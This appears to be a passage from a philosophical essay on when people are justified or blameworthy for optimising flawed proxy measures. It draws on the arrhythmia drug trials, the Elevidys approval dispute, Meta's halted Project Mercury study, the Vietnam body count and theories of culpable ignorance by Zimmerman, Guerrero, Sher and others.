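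If duties depend on evidence, as the Prospective View holds, so do the rights that correspond to them. Zimmerman accepts that an innocent defendant has no right to an acquittal when prosecutors have made a compelling case in good faith. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this "bracing, though not implausible". The same reasoning leads to the uncomfortable conclusion that, if the evidence before 1989 did favour the drugs, doctors violated no right of the patients the drugs killed.

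### Elevidys

Regulators have recently disagreed over a surrogate for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. Patients lack a working form of the protein dystrophin. Elevidys, Sarepta Therapeutics' gene therapy, carries a gene for a shortened version called micro-dystrophin. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2023 for boys aged four and five, on data showing that treated boys made more micro-dystrophin. Peter Marks, who then ran the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, overruled his reviewers to approve it.

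The dispute was about what the surrogate could show. The treatment supplies the gene for micro-dystrophin, so finding the protein in a boy's muscle is good evidence that the gene arrived and is working. But it does not establish that the shortened protein protects the muscle. A head teacher who drills her pupils on the test's word list has a similar problem if she treats their vocabulary marks as evidence of comprehension.

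The placebo-controlled EMBARK trial was meant to settle the question. After a year, treated boys had gained 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and boys on placebo had gained 1.9, a difference that could easily have been chance. Marks relied on better results from secondary measures, such as the time a boy takes to get up from the floor, and overruled his staff again. In June 2024 the FDA gave full approval for patients who could walk and accelerated approval for those who could not. In July 2025 the European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended against approval because the same trial had not shown that Elevidys improved movement.

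By then two patients had died of liver failure. Both had lost the ability to walk, and for such patients the American approval still depended on the surrogate. The FDA asked Sarepta to suspend shipments, and the company at first refused but agreed in July 2025. About a week later the agency recommended lifting the hold for patients who could walk. In November it added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, and restricted the drug to patients aged four and over who could walk, as BioSpace's *Sarepta could be ‘potential turnaround story’ with catalysts lined up into 2027* recounts.

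Later results have been better. In January 2026 Sarepta Therapeutics' *Sarepta Announces Positive Topline Three-Year EMBARK Results* reported that, three years after treatment, 52 boys scored 4.39 points higher on the movement scale than a comparison group of 73 untreated boys. The company also reported that the disease had slowed by 70 per cent or more on two timed tests. In October it presented two-year data on 25 patients aged eight to twelve, and the comparison was again favourable.

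Neither comparison was randomised. According to BioSpace's *Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy Staves Off Disease Three Years After Treatment*, the investigators switched the two arms of EMBARK after the first year, so the boys who had been on placebo got the drug. Sarepta therefore had to use untreated boys from outside the trial as its control group, and weighted the data to make the groups comparable. Weighting can correct only for recorded differences. Even if the surrogate turns out to have been a good one, that would not show that the FDA was right to rely on it in 2023, because a defence that ignores bad luck must also ignore good luck.

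### The conditions that come with the defence

Someone who claims to have acted well on the evidence takes on some obligations. As Campbell saw, a test that tracks learning under normal teaching may stop doing so once head teachers can lose their jobs over it. So the defence justifies, at most, putting limited pressure on the measure. Neth suggests that using a proxy may be fine "if you don’t optimize too hard". For example, the authority could use the scores to decide which schools to visit, but not replace anybody on the scores alone.

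The evidence also goes out of date. Jill chose drug B because it would partly cure John, so she has to look at his skin again next week. The head needs a check on the target that doesn't rely on the test, such as a science quiz each term. Accelerated approval requires confirmatory trials for the same reason, and the original justification weakens if a manufacturer delays them for years.

The point about options implies that people should be told about a measure's flaws. John is an adult who can choose between a partial cure and a gamble, so Jill can ask him. If she hides the uncertainty, she makes the decision for him when she doesn't have to. Parents who read that their child's school is near the top of the table should also read there that the test doesn't cover science, so that they can buy a science book or complain. The boxed warning on Elevidys covers the liver risk, but families also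 need to know how much of the claimed benefit is based on protein levels and how much on boys' ability to get up off the floor.

Finally, the user needs to decide in advance what would make her stop. A head whose scores have risen for three years has a reputation to protect, and she will easily think of reasons to discount the science marks.

### Stopping when the target declines

Neth proposes a rule of this kind, which he calls "chill optimization". The user builds the best proxy they can and starts optimising it. If the target begins to get worse, they stop, look for a better proxy, and begin again. They only need to know whether the target is going up or down, and don't need to measure it. In the two-subject school that starts at (3, 3), the head would stop adding reading just after the peak.

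The rule doesn't guarantee reaching the best state, or even an improvement, since the target may fall from the first step. It does prevent the long decline that comes from continuing to optimise. Neth thinks the rule is plausible for public policy, though he notes that laws and institutions may keep people optimising after a measure has failed.

It also depends on seeing the decline, and people mostly use proxies because the target is hard to see. For example, on the one-year figures for the heart drugs, a doctor with twenty such patients would expect one to die without the drugs and two with them. No doctor could tell from one extra death that the treatment was responsible, and the heart traces looked excellent. Fainting and other non-fatal warning signs were about equally common in both groups, so these would not have alerted anyone either.

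A patient's decline is not always a reason to stop treatment. Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lose the ability to walk with or without treatment, so a doctor who stopped whenever a patient got worse would abandon even a drug that was slowing the disease. She needs to know how the boy would have done without the drug, and she can't learn that just by observing him.

The rule therefore works much better with a comparison group. The arrhythmia investigators could stop two drugs after 22 months because they had similar patients on placebo. They continued with a third drug, moricizine, and, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), changed the entry rules to find patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmia. In August 1991 they stopped that part early too, again because of excess deaths. The placebo group let the investigators discover that suppressing the beats had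 failed with all three drugs, each time before they had enrolled everyone they planned to.

An education authority could do something similar by introducing the test in half its schools first. Where no comparison is possible, a user of the measure could set a date and stop using it unless there is evidence by then that the target has improved. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which seems right if the harm would be hard to see. It is still a poor safeguard for treatments that can't be undone. Elevidys is given as a single infusion, so stopping protects only future patients.

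### The excuse for never looking

Justifying a measure as the "best available" seems to excuse laziness. If a school head's duties depend on the evidence she has, she can apparently limit them by not gathering any. Similarly, an authority that never pays anyone to design a second test can truthfully say it has only one.

Zimmerman's theory is vulnerable to this. In his 2008 book he made duties depend on the evidence "available" to a person, but admitted he could not say exactly what "available" meant. After Smith's objection he narrowed this evidence to beliefs the person has actually formed and is justified in holding. On the narrower version, a letter about science lying unopened on the head's desk does not affect what she ought to put in the timetable.

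But looking for more information is also an act, and anyone who uses this defence has to judge it by the same standard as the other options. Suppose a blood test would show Jill which of drugs A and C is the cure. She could then be sure of an outcome worth 50 instead of 40, so she ought to order the test whenever its cost and delay together come to less than 10. Drug B is the best choice only if finding out more would take too much money or time. The head can open the letter without expense or delay. For measures in general, Neth's ideal proxy loss is the figure to weigh against the cost of finding out more.

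However, nobody knows how large the loss is before investigating it. A sensible user would start with checks that take few resources and commit more if the results were worrying.

A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews grants that Zimmerman can accept a duty to inquire, so his view need not encourage complacency. But the reviewer objects that it misdescribes the purpose of inquiry, because conscientious people ask questions to find out what they already owe others, whereas on Zimmerman's view their questions create new duties. Either way, if the head never inquired when it was easy to do so, she did not take the best of her options, and the defence fails by its own standard. Her blame also depends on whether she deliberately avoided inquiring and on what she does once a better measure turns up.

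How hard someone must look for a better measure before using this defence depends on what they are able to find out. No single cardiologist in 1985 could have found out whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives, because doing so took 27 centres and nearly 1,500 patients. If the profession could have run a large trial years earlier and didn't, each doctor might have been justified while the profession as a whole was not. Similarly, a head teacher can write a science quiz but can't redesign the national test. Her authority could test a few hundred pupils in science every year for very little money. If it has used the same reading and mathematics papers for fifteen years without ever doing this, it doesn't know whether they are the best available.

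## The view that only conscious wrongdoing is blameworthy

An optimiser who did not choose her best option has no justification, but she may still have an excuse. The leading volitionists, Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy, think she usually does. They hold that people are to blame only for acts they consciously believed to be wrong when they did them, and for what follows from those acts. Hardly anyone who optimises a flawed measure believes at the time that doing so is wrong.

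### The regress argument

Zimmerman published the original argument in 1997, and Rosen and Levy have defended versions of it. Following the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it goes roughly like this:

1. Someone who does wrong without believing that it is wrong is to blame only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. People cannot choose their beliefs at will, so she is to blame for her ignorance only if she is to blame for some earlier act or omission that led to it.
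3. The earlier act has to pass the same test as any other. Either she believed at the time that it was wrong, or she is to blame for not believing it.
4. If she did not believe it, the question moves back to a still earlier act, and so on.
5. The chain can end only in an act that she did while consciously believing it to be wrong. If there was no such act, she is not to blame for anything along the chain.

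Akrasia is acting against one's own judgement about what one ought to do. Rosen concludes that "the only possible locus of original responsibility is an akratic act".

The first step is easy to accept in everyday cases. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a pilot starts her take-off without releasing the gust lock, which holds the aircraft's control surfaces still while it is parked. She doesn't realise she is doing anything wrong, and before blaming her, most people would ask why. They would blame her if she had skipped the checklist, but not if a mechanic had wired the warning light wrongly. Levy's explanation is that we may blame people only if we could reasonably have expected them to act differently. We can expect that only if their own reasoning could have led them to it, because a person who sees no reason against an act could avoid it only by accident.

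More controversially, volitionists apply the same principle to ignorance about morality. In 1942 the policemen of Battalion 101 shot Jewish women and children at Józefów. The argument implies that any of them who sincerely believed they were doing right were to blame for the shootings only if they were to blame for that belief. Rosen thinks that a person also acts from ignorance if she admits that her act is morally wrong but believes that self-interest sometimes outweighs morality.

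Most philosophers take conclusions like these as a sign that the argument is flawed, but volitionists accept them. Zimmerman and Levy think that clear cases of akrasia are rare, and therefore that most ordinary blame is mistaken. Rosen mainly argues that we can seldom tell whether an act was akratic. Someone who resolves to do the right thing and then doesn't may have acted against her own judgement, or she may have persuaded herself when the time came that she needn't do it. Only the first is akrasia, but the two look much the same from outside.

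### A manager who thinks the measure is good enough

A hypothetical manager runs a boiler-servicing company's telephone helpline. Her target is to get callers' heating working, and she pays advisers bonuses based on a proxy measure, the number of calls they each finish in an hour. She knows the measure is flawed, because an adviser can finish a call quickly by telling the caller to switch the boiler off and on and ring back if that fails. But she sincerely thinks it is good enough. In fact, she should have dropped the bonuses, because they leave hundreds of elderly customers without heating for days each winter.

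The manager knows specifically what the flaw is, but she does not believe she is doing wrong. Under the regress argument, she is therefore to blame only if she is to blame for thinking the measure good enough. She formed that opinion three years ago after a short trial and hasn't gone back to it. Last autumn a colleague offered to take her through the records of repeat calls, and she declined because she had a budget to finish. She thought the budget mattered more, so she did not believe she was doing wrong then either. If we went back to the training course where she learned to trust figures like these, we would still find her doing what seemed sensible to her, so the view excuses her.

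A volitionist would still excuse her if she had read the complaints and knew that customers were sitting in cold flats because of the bonuses, but thought that answering everybody quickly justified this. She would then be ignorant of a moral truth, which on this view excuses as fully as ignorance of a fact. But if she thought last autumn, "I really ought to look at those records before I renew the bonuses", and then renewed them without looking, she is to blame for that and for the harm she saw might follow.

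Volitionists can still say that the bonuses were wrong. The company can scrap them, compensate the customers and move the manager to another job without deciding that she deserves blame. But the view also implies that an anxious colleague who runs an identical scheme while thinking she ought to stop it is to blame, although the manager who never thought about it is not, and this is harder to accept. Alexander Guerrero and others object that people could then avoid blame by not thinking about whether their acts are wrong.

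### Stored beliefs and known harms

Ishtiyaque Haji and Rik Peels reply that a belief can count towards blame even when the person does not have it in mind. Haji's example is Tara, who drinks a third gin and tonic without thinking about it. She believes it is wrong to get drunk, and would presumably say so if asked, so she seems blameworthy.

Zimmerman argued that people can act on a belief, or in defiance of it, only if it is in their mind at the time. Peels answers that stored beliefs constantly affect decisions. A person who goes to the park because she needs a break may also be going because she believes it is pleasant and her friends will be there, though she thinks of neither. Levy objects that people can deliberately guide their behaviour only by reasons they are aware of, so Tara could not have reasoned her way to stopping. That may be true at the moment she lifts the glass, but she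 could have brought the thought to mind with very little effort, which is probably why people are inclined to blame her.

If Haji and Peels are right, far fewer managers have an excuse. Some who call a measure good enough must have once concluded that it wasn't, and then stopped thinking about it. Haji would also blame people who deceive themselves, such as a woman who lets her libertarian friends persuade her that she needn't pay her taxes, while still believing underneath that she must. A manager whose own pay depends on the call figures could easily deceive herself in the same way. But the sincere manager has no belief, stored or otherwise, that she is doing wrong, because she can have a stored belief that the measure is flawed without thinking it wrong to use.

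Elizabeth Harman's reply applies to the sincere manager, because Harman thinks blame requires only awareness of the features that make an act wrong. If the manager pays bonuses that she knows leave old people in the cold, her opinion that doing so is worth it does not excuse her.

Whether the manager is to blame then depends largely on what she is mistaken about when she thinks the measure is good enough. If she believes that one caller in five hundred goes without heating, and the true figure is one in ten, her mistake is factual. She knows about a little harm, but not the amount that makes the scheme wrong, so on Harman's view she may still have an excuse. If she has the right figure and finds it acceptable, her mistake is moral and Harman would blame her. People who defend a measure as good enough rarely say whether they think it harms few people or think the harm is acceptable, and asking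 them how many people they think it harms is a good way to find out.

Rosen would reply that this is unfair to anyone who believes, through no fault of her own, that there is no compelling reason against what she is doing. His reply is most persuasive in close cases. Optimising any measure sacrifices something, and it seems harsh to blame a manager who has the right figures, thinks hard about the trade-off and gets it slightly wrong. His reply is much less persuasive when the harm is severe and obvious, as it was at Józefów.

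William FitzPatrick accepts more of the regress argument, but he thinks people can be to blame for their ignorance without consciously neglecting a duty to find out. His example is Mr Potter, a powerful businessman who regards his ruthless methods as "permissibly aggressive". FitzPatrick blames Potter if he could have learned better and failed to because of vices such as arrogance, laziness or incuriosity. Levy replies that we can't reasonably expect Potter to change, because nothing in Potter's own thinking gives him a reason to. Potter doesn't see these traits as vices, and he dismisses every challenge as irrelevant.

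The manager who turned down the repeat-call records resembles Potter, but Levy's defence applies less well to her. She wants callers' heating to work, and the records she was offered would have shown whether it did, so she had a reason to look at them that she herself would have recognised. Most people who use a proxy measure because they care about the target have the same kind of reason to check it.

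### Choosing not to know

Wilful ignorance is harder for the view, because people seem to be to blame for having arranged not to know. Holly Smith's 1983 term "benighting act" covers any act or omission that leaves a person without a true belief about the wrongness of what she does later. The manager performs one if she tells her analysts to stop sending her the repeat-call figures. The regress argument can handle this case if she believed it was wrong to stop the figures, since blame for the cold flats then traces back to her instruction. The difficult cases are those in which people avoid the knowledge before they have any definite belief about what they owe to anyone.

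*Must We Worry About Epistemic Shirkers?* (Bruno 2024) repeats an example from the Watergate scandal. Gordon Liddy was preparing a break-in at the Democratic Party's headquarters when the treasurer of President Nixon's re-election committee asked its finance chairman why Liddy wanted $83,000. The chairman told him that neither of them wanted to know.

In Bruno's main case, a fictional man named Terry follows a pop singer who has begun to campaign on moral issues. He is comfortable with his way of life and would rather not learn what is wrong with it, so he unsubscribes, hoping this will also protect him from blame. The next day the singer posts that a certain brand of trainers is made with child labour. A week later Terry buys a pair, and by then he has no reasonable way of finding out how they were made.

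Terry might be to blame for breaking another obligation, which was not to make his obligation about the trainers unknowable. But if people are to blame only for breaking obligations that they could have known about, he might escape blame here too by making this second obligation unknowable, for instance by staying away from moral philosophy altogether. He could do the same with a further obligation to keep that one knowable, and so on indefinitely. Roy Sorensen, who raised the problem in 1995, concluded that we have some obligations that we cannot know about.

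In 2015, Jan Willem Wieland proposed a different solution with two obligations: not to buy the trainers, and not to make or keep either obligation unknowable. Because the second obligation also applies to itself, no third is needed to protect it. Wieland imagines a judge who has made this law and wants to apply it to the shirker. The shirker can't object that nobody has yet convinced him it is a good law, because he only has to be able to know that it binds him.

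Bruno points out that this is not a legal case and that nobody has told Terry what his obligations are. Terry would be to blame for breaking the second obligation only if he could have known about it, and few people outside this small debate would ever think of it. People may never have come across a rule, even if it forbids them to hide it from themselves.

Bruno's own solution doesn't need a special rule, because nobody can set out to avoid learning of an obligation unless it has occurred to her that there may be one. Bruno compares shirkers to people in Berlin who throw lit fireworks into underground stations on New Year's Eve. They don't know that they will hurt anyone, but they know that they might, so their ignorance is no excuse. Terry also isn't excused by having no idea which obligation he would break. If a pill was certain to make you break a promise, punch a stranger or shout a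 racist insult, it would be wrong to take it even if you couldn't tell which you would do.

Bruno would excuse a student who skips the news to keep a clear head before an exam, if it hasn't occurred to her that the broadcast might matter morally. By the same test, Bruno would excuse a manager who doesn't look at the repeat-call records because she supposes they are routine and has a budget to finish, but not one who avoids them because she suspects they would oblige her to scrap bonuses she wants to keep. Bruno also considers how hard it is to find out, so a manager who would have had to close the helpline for a month to collect the records might have an excuse.

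A strict volitionist can't simply adopt this solution, because Bruno blames shirkers for a kind of recklessness and accepts that some of them never consciously believe they are doing wrong. On the volitionist view, the second manager is to blame only if she thought, as she sent her colleague away, that she ought to hear him out. If she told herself instead that nobody can read everything, she has an excuse, even though she sent him away because of what she suspected. This is a strong objection to requiring a conscious belief in wrongness.

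### The halted research at Meta

School districts in the United States are suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap over harm to their students, and their lawyers allege something close to wilful ignorance. Their *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) quotes a senior data scientist at Meta who worried that trying to increase the number of sessions gave the company a reason to make its product "more addictive", with little extra benefit to users. If the target is to give users something of value, the number of sessions is a proxy, and the data scientist knew of this specific flaw in it.

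The research was a 2020 project, code-named Project Mercury, in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook. According to internal documents reported by Carrier Management (2025), people who stopped for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves with others less. The districts allege that Meta then ended the project instead of investigating further, and blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company. They quote one employee who insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. Another feared that Meta would look like a tobacco company that knew cigarettes were harmful and kept quiet. Reuters corrected its report, *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, to remove a mention of Instagram, since the study concerned Facebook.

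The districts also say that Meta lied in December 2020, when the Senate asked whether it could determine if heavier use among teenage girls was correlated with depression and Meta answered "No". But a study of people who give up Facebook for a week does not by itself show whether teenage girls who use it more are more depressed.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, says that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the allegations rest on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". In posts quoted by LegalReader, he describes the project as a pilot that tried to overcome expectation effects and failed. People know when they have given up Facebook, and those who have heard that it is bad for them expect to feel better. The arrhythmia investigators could guard against this with a placebo, which isn't possible in a study of giving up Facebook. Stone's objection is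 serious, but it doesn't show that expectations explain the whole effect. According to the filing, Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, asked whether anyone could really claim that expectations explained all of it.

Both sides accept that the study took place, that some participants felt better and that Meta stopped it, but they disagree about whether the result was sound and why Meta stopped. The internal documents were not public when the districts made their filing. The *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order* of 2026 lets one district, Breathitt in Kentucky, take its claims to trial, but a judge can allow that without deciding that the allegations are true. According to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, the companies settled the first federal school district case in May 2026, so no jury ruled on the allegation there, although juries found against Meta in other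 lawsuits that year.

If Stone is right, Meta had a good reason to end this study, and the remaining question is whether it should have designed a better one. If the districts are right, blame depends on what the people who ended it were thinking. An executive who accepted the finding, thought the company ought to follow it up and stopped the project anyway would have committed an akratic benighting act, and even Zimmerman would blame her. An executive who only suspected that the finding was right, and preferred not to have it confirmed, would be a shirker, whom Bruno would blame and a strict volitionist might not. One who sincerely believed that bad press explained the result would have an excuse on the volitionist view, even if that belief was convenient. The employees who thought the result valid may not have been the ones who made the decision.

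The rest of the filing does not fit wilful ignorance very well. It reports that Meta surveyed more than 1,000 mental health clinicians in 2022 and began to follow 4,000 American teenagers in 2023. A company that was simply trying not to know would not have done this research. The districts' main complaint is that Meta knew about the harm and hid it. Internal messages can be good evidence of what employees believed about harm, but a volitionist would also need evidence that an employee believed they were acting wrongly before blaming them, and people seldom put that in writing.

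## The view that running or overlooking a risk is enough for blame

Suppose the helpline manager thinks the bonuses may well be leaving people without heating, but she isn't sure, and she renews them because the call figures look good. Many philosophers think that running this risk is enough to make her blameworthy. A volitionist would excuse her, because she has no conscious belief that she is doing wrong.

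Alexander Guerrero's main example in *Don't Know, Don't Kill* (2007) is a man deciding whether to kill a pig for dinner. The man gives reasonable thought to whether pigs matter morally in a way that would make this wrong, but he can't settle the question. He has plenty of other food that he would enjoy and knows to be permissible, yet he kills the pig because he likes the taste. Guerrero asks readers to assume that the killing is in fact wrong. The man is not to blame for his ignorance, since the question is hard and he made a fair effort to answer it. Guerrero argues that he is still to blame for the killing, because he knew he didn't know whether it was wrong and had no good reason to go ahead.

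If Guerrero is right, the regress argument fails at its first step, because a person can be to blame for acting in ignorance without being to blame for the ignorance. His example concerns moral uncertainty, but an optimiser is more often unsure of a fact, such as how many callers are in the cold. Guerrero says that his arguments also work for factual ignorance, with suitable changes.

A volitionist could answer that the man may not have believed it was wrong to take such chances. In that case he was ignorant about the ethics of risk, and the regress starts again. But Guerrero doesn't think blame depends on that belief. He faults people who act casually despite their own doubts for ignoring moral reasons they believe are present, and he considers this a failing in its own right. The manager who shrugs at the thought of cold flats has this failing even if she has never formed a view about risk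 in general.

### Forgetting to check

People who use flawed measures often do harm by failing to do something. Suppose a head teacher knows that the test omits science and plans to set a science quiz each term, but forgets during a busy autumn. She isn't thinking about the risk when she forgets, so it is not obvious how awareness of risk could make her blameworthy.

Goodrich's *In Defense of Moderation* (2023) describes a lifeguard, Anne, who pulls a drowning baby out of a pool and gives it standard CPR. The baby dies, though it would have lived if she had used the procedure for infants. Anne had never heard of that procedure because she left her training early to smoke, knowing that she might miss something important. At the pool she did her best with what she knew. If she is to blame for the death, it is because she was aware of that risk when she left the training.

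Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless develop a theory of this type in *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions*. They hold that people are responsible for an unwitting omission if they had an earlier opportunity to avoid it. Having such an opportunity requires a general awareness of the risk, but not a decision to run it, let alone a belief that running it was wrong. Suppose the head teacher knew in August that she loses track of things once term begins, and could have put the quizzes in the school calendar. On this view, she is to blame for the missing quiz even if she never decided against using the calendar.

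Other theories that trace blame back to an earlier moment require only that the result was reasonably foreseeable. Miller, in *The Epistemic Condition*, argues that this requirement is too weak, because people can do everything they should to inform themselves and still not foresee something foreseeable. If blameless ignorance excuses what people do, it should also excuse the consequences they blamelessly failed to foresee. Requiring actual foresight would solve this problem, but Miller notes that we would then be to blame for ignorant wrongdoing less often than we think. Nelkin and Rickless lessen this difficulty by allowing the foresight to be vague, so the head teacher need only have known that she might neglect some check.

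### Risks that nobody noticed

Some people are not even vaguely aware of the risk. The head teacher who draws up her timetable in an afternoon, without asking what the lost hours were for, is one of them. Philosophers who would blame her do so because of what she could have noticed.

In George Sher's best-known case, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mother called Alessandra leaves the family dog in her van on a hot day while she collects her children from school. The pick-up has never taken long, but this time she spends hours sorting out a dispute over a punishment. She forgets the dog and later finds it unconscious. Alessandra had no ill will towards the dog, and there was nothing wrong with leaving it for a couple of minutes, so there seems to be no earlier fault to trace her blame to. Sher still thinks she is to blame, because she could and should have remembered the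 dog.

The "should" comes from Alessandra's other duties. She can't look after a dog she has forgotten, so her duty to look after it also sets a standard for what she keeps in mind. Similarly, a head teacher responsible for her pupils' learning ought to notice when science has disappeared from the timetable. The "could" concerns mental capacities, which Randolph Clarke takes to include the capacities to turn one's attention to something, to raise a question, to remember, and to notice features of a situation and appreciate why they matter. In *Ignorance, Revision, and Common Sense*, he defends much everyday blame by arguing that people ordinarily have these capacities and that his opponents have not shown otherwise.

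William FitzPatrick judges whether a person is to blame for her ignorance by asking what we could reasonably have expected of her, given her capacities and opportunities. The answer depends partly on her job. In *Ignorancia culpable*, González-Martín (2022) applies this test to engineers and argues that people who design intelligent technology have extra duties to inform themselves. He also imagines an air force commander who sends autonomous drones against enemy convoys that turn out to be full of refugees. The commander's ignorance is no excuse if he would probably have discovered the refugees by investigating as carefully as his position required. By the same reasoning, we can expect a head teacher, but not a supply teacher covering one reading lesson, to look at the whole timetable.

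It is hard to establish that someone had a capacity she didn't use. Sher holds that Alessandra could have remembered the dog if she would have done so in an appropriate range of similar situations, but he has to specify the range. If she would nearly always forget the dog during such a dispute, perhaps she could not have remembered it. But if remembering it in one imaginary situation is enough, almost anyone could have noticed almost anything. Clarke looks at how the person has done in the past. But a head who used to spot gaps in timetables may have lost the ability, and one who often misses them may be able to see them but not care. Miller points out that even conscientious people's capacities sometimes fail them.

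Critics also doubt that an unused capacity shows anything bad about a person. Sher answers that Alessandra's lapse came from traits that make her who she is, such as devotion to her children and anxiety about conflict. Neither trait is a fault, and Neil Levy and Angela Smith deny that a merely causal connection between such traits and a lapse can justify blame. In *What Does It Say About Me?*, Greenberg raises a similar objection to Joseph Raz's and H. L. A. Hart's accounts of negligence, and thinks a theory must also consider the quality of the person's will.

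FitzPatrick's version does better here because he blames people for ignorance only when it results from vices like Potter's. A head who never asks about science because she dislikes bad news seems more to blame than one who usually asks every year but forgot once, even though their pupils lost the same lessons.

### Why general knowledge is not enough for recklessness

Everyone who uses a measure knows that measures are imperfect. If awareness of risk is enough for blame, then anyone who has optimised a measure seems to have been reckless.

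Guerrero faces a similar objection. His principle is that someone who knows she doesn't know whether a living thing has significant moral status is to blame for killing it, unless she believes that something of substantial moral significance compels her to. A woman who is 95 per cent sure that trees have no such status would then be to blame for having them felled for paper. A parallel principle would condemn most driving, since nobody knows that a trip won't kill someone. Guerrero suggests limiting such principles to people who are less than, say, 80 per cent sure, and remarks that anyone that unsure of not hitting someone shouldn't be driving. He imagines a driver who really was unsure, and could have travelled another way, telling her victim "I knew this was a non-trivial possibility, but I really hate the bus".

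A fixed level of confidence is too crude a test for measures. A manager who is 90 per cent sure that her bonuses are harmless would pass it, but a one-in-ten chance of leaving old people without heating is serious. So whether a risk is "substantial", as the definition of recklessness requires, has to depend on how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. She can't learn either from general knowledge about measures, which applies equally to a measure that decides who gets a kidney and one that decides who wins an office quiz. To be reckless, she needs at least a rough belief about the measure she is using, for instance that paying people to raise this number may hurt callers, but she need not know how.

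The risk must also be unjustifiable, which depends on what she stands to gain and what else she could do. Guerrero illustrates one way to judge this. If there is a 50 per cent chance that pigs matter, and killing one that matters is a loss of 100, killing it is worth the risk only if it brings a gain of more than 50. He doesn't adopt this reading of his principle, partly because people seldom have such figures, but the calculation helps show what a precaution does.

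Suppose the manager's bonuses shorten everyone's phone wait, a gain of 10 over the winter. If they also leave customers without heating, the loss is 100. She can have someone ring back a sample of callers each month, at a cost of 1, which would reveal the problem early enough to prevent three-quarters of the harm.

| Chance that the bonuses do harm | Expected result without the check | Expected result with the check |
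|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | −10 | +4 |
| 5 per cent | +5 | +7.75 |
| 0.5 per cent | +9.5 | +8.9 |

If the chance of harm is 20 per cent, the bonuses are justifiable only with the check. At 5 per cent, they are better than no bonuses even without the check, but she has no good reason to skip a cheap precaution that removes most of the risk. At 0.5 per cent, the check costs more than it saves. On these figures, the check is worth having whenever the chance of harm exceeds about 1.3 per cent.

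General knowledge can still create a duty to find out more. Guerrero compares two people who want to know whether an abandoned house is empty. One is counting the town's residents, so he need only knock, put his head round the door and shout. The other is about to demolish the house and should look in every room, perhaps twice. A researcher who tabulates call figures is like the person counting residents, and a manager who attaches pay to them is like the person demolishing the house. But the duty has limits. Guerrero describes a kitchen light switch that gives two people in New York heart attacks by some completely obscure route, and nobody has to investigate that possibility before turning on a light.

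A head teacher with only general knowledge is therefore not reckless about the lost science, but she may be to blame for not finding out what the test covers, since a lot depends on it and the specification is easy to read. Once she has specific knowledge, she knows who may be hurt and roughly how, so Guerrero's approach would normally blame her for cutting science without arranging a check, unless she had a strong reason. With observed knowledge, she no longer has a risk to weigh, because the harm is happening.

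Sher and Clarke would also blame some people for not realising something they could have found out. Suppose the head has two years of entry tests but has never compared them. She doesn't know that her pupils are falling behind, and may not suspect it, but she could find out in ten minutes. Guerrero could blame her only by arguing that the decision she faced required her to look.

### The body count in Vietnam

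An army fighting a conventional war can measure its progress by the cities it takes. *The War in Numbers* suggests that the United States' heavy reliance on statistics in Vietnam was perhaps inevitable, because counting captured cities rarely works against guerrillas. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, had used statistical analysis to help manage the Army Air Forces in the Second World War, and he may have made that reliance heavier than it would otherwise have been.

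General William Westmoreland's strategy was attrition, wearing the enemy down until they could not or would not go on fighting. The proxy for that target was the body count, the number of enemy dead that American units reported. Units could report deaths that had not happened, and even an accurate count would be a poor measure of progress if the enemy could bear the losses. War on the Rocks argues that the second flaw was the serious one, because the US military vastly underestimated how many casualties the enemy would accept and how far they could control their losses by refusing to fight.

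*Review of The War Managers (1977) by Douglas Kinnard* (2007) recounts that in September 1974 Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who had served in Vietnam, posted a questionnaire to 173 Army generals. According to War Room, it had 60 items and went to generals who had commanded in South Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. About two-thirds replied. Kinnard, quoted in the obituary *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), reported that 61 per cent of them said the body count was "grossly exaggerated", although it was "the key factor in measuring results in the war". History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* gives their answer as the milder "often inflated". A review by MIM, a Maoist group hostile to the war, also reports that 61 per cent chose "often inflated", and adds that 55 per cent called the figures "misleading".

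The generals' comments help explain why the body counts were inflated. One wrote that many commanders "resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief", meaning their removal from command. In an exchange in the obituary, a colonel tells a general that the Viet Cong are getting harder to find, and the general answers that brigade commanders are not hard to find. American soldiers also died on body-counting missions, and another respondent shuddered to think how many.

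These percentages do not show how many generals were reckless, because Kinnard surveyed them after the Paris peace agreement of 1973. Their answers are retrospective, and those who were unhappy with the war may have been more willing to reply. But some clearly had doubts at the time. One recalled a division commander "whose reports I never believed or trusted".

A general in 1968 might have suspected that the counts were false and still judged his subordinates by them because that was how the Army worked. If he didn't think this was wrong, a volitionist would excuse him. Guerrero's approach focuses instead on the general's knowledge that he couldn't trust the numbers and that men might die in pursuit of them. The risk was substantial, so blame depends on whether he had a good enough reason to run it.

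War on the Rocks partly justifies the body count on the grounds that much of the American effort was against well-equipped, centrally organised units rather than part-time insurgents, so commanders needed to know how many of the enemy they were killing. That is a reason to collect the count, but it hardly justifies letting careers depend on it, which gave officers a motive to lie. Some generals managed to give it less weight. Frederick Weyand, who commanded the 25th Infantry Division, told an interviewer quoted by HistoryNet that he didn't know his division's body count and "didn't care a hell of a lot". A general who suspected inflation but kept rewarding high counts without having them checked was therefore probably reckless, while one who discounted the numbers and compared them with the weapons his men had captured may not have been.

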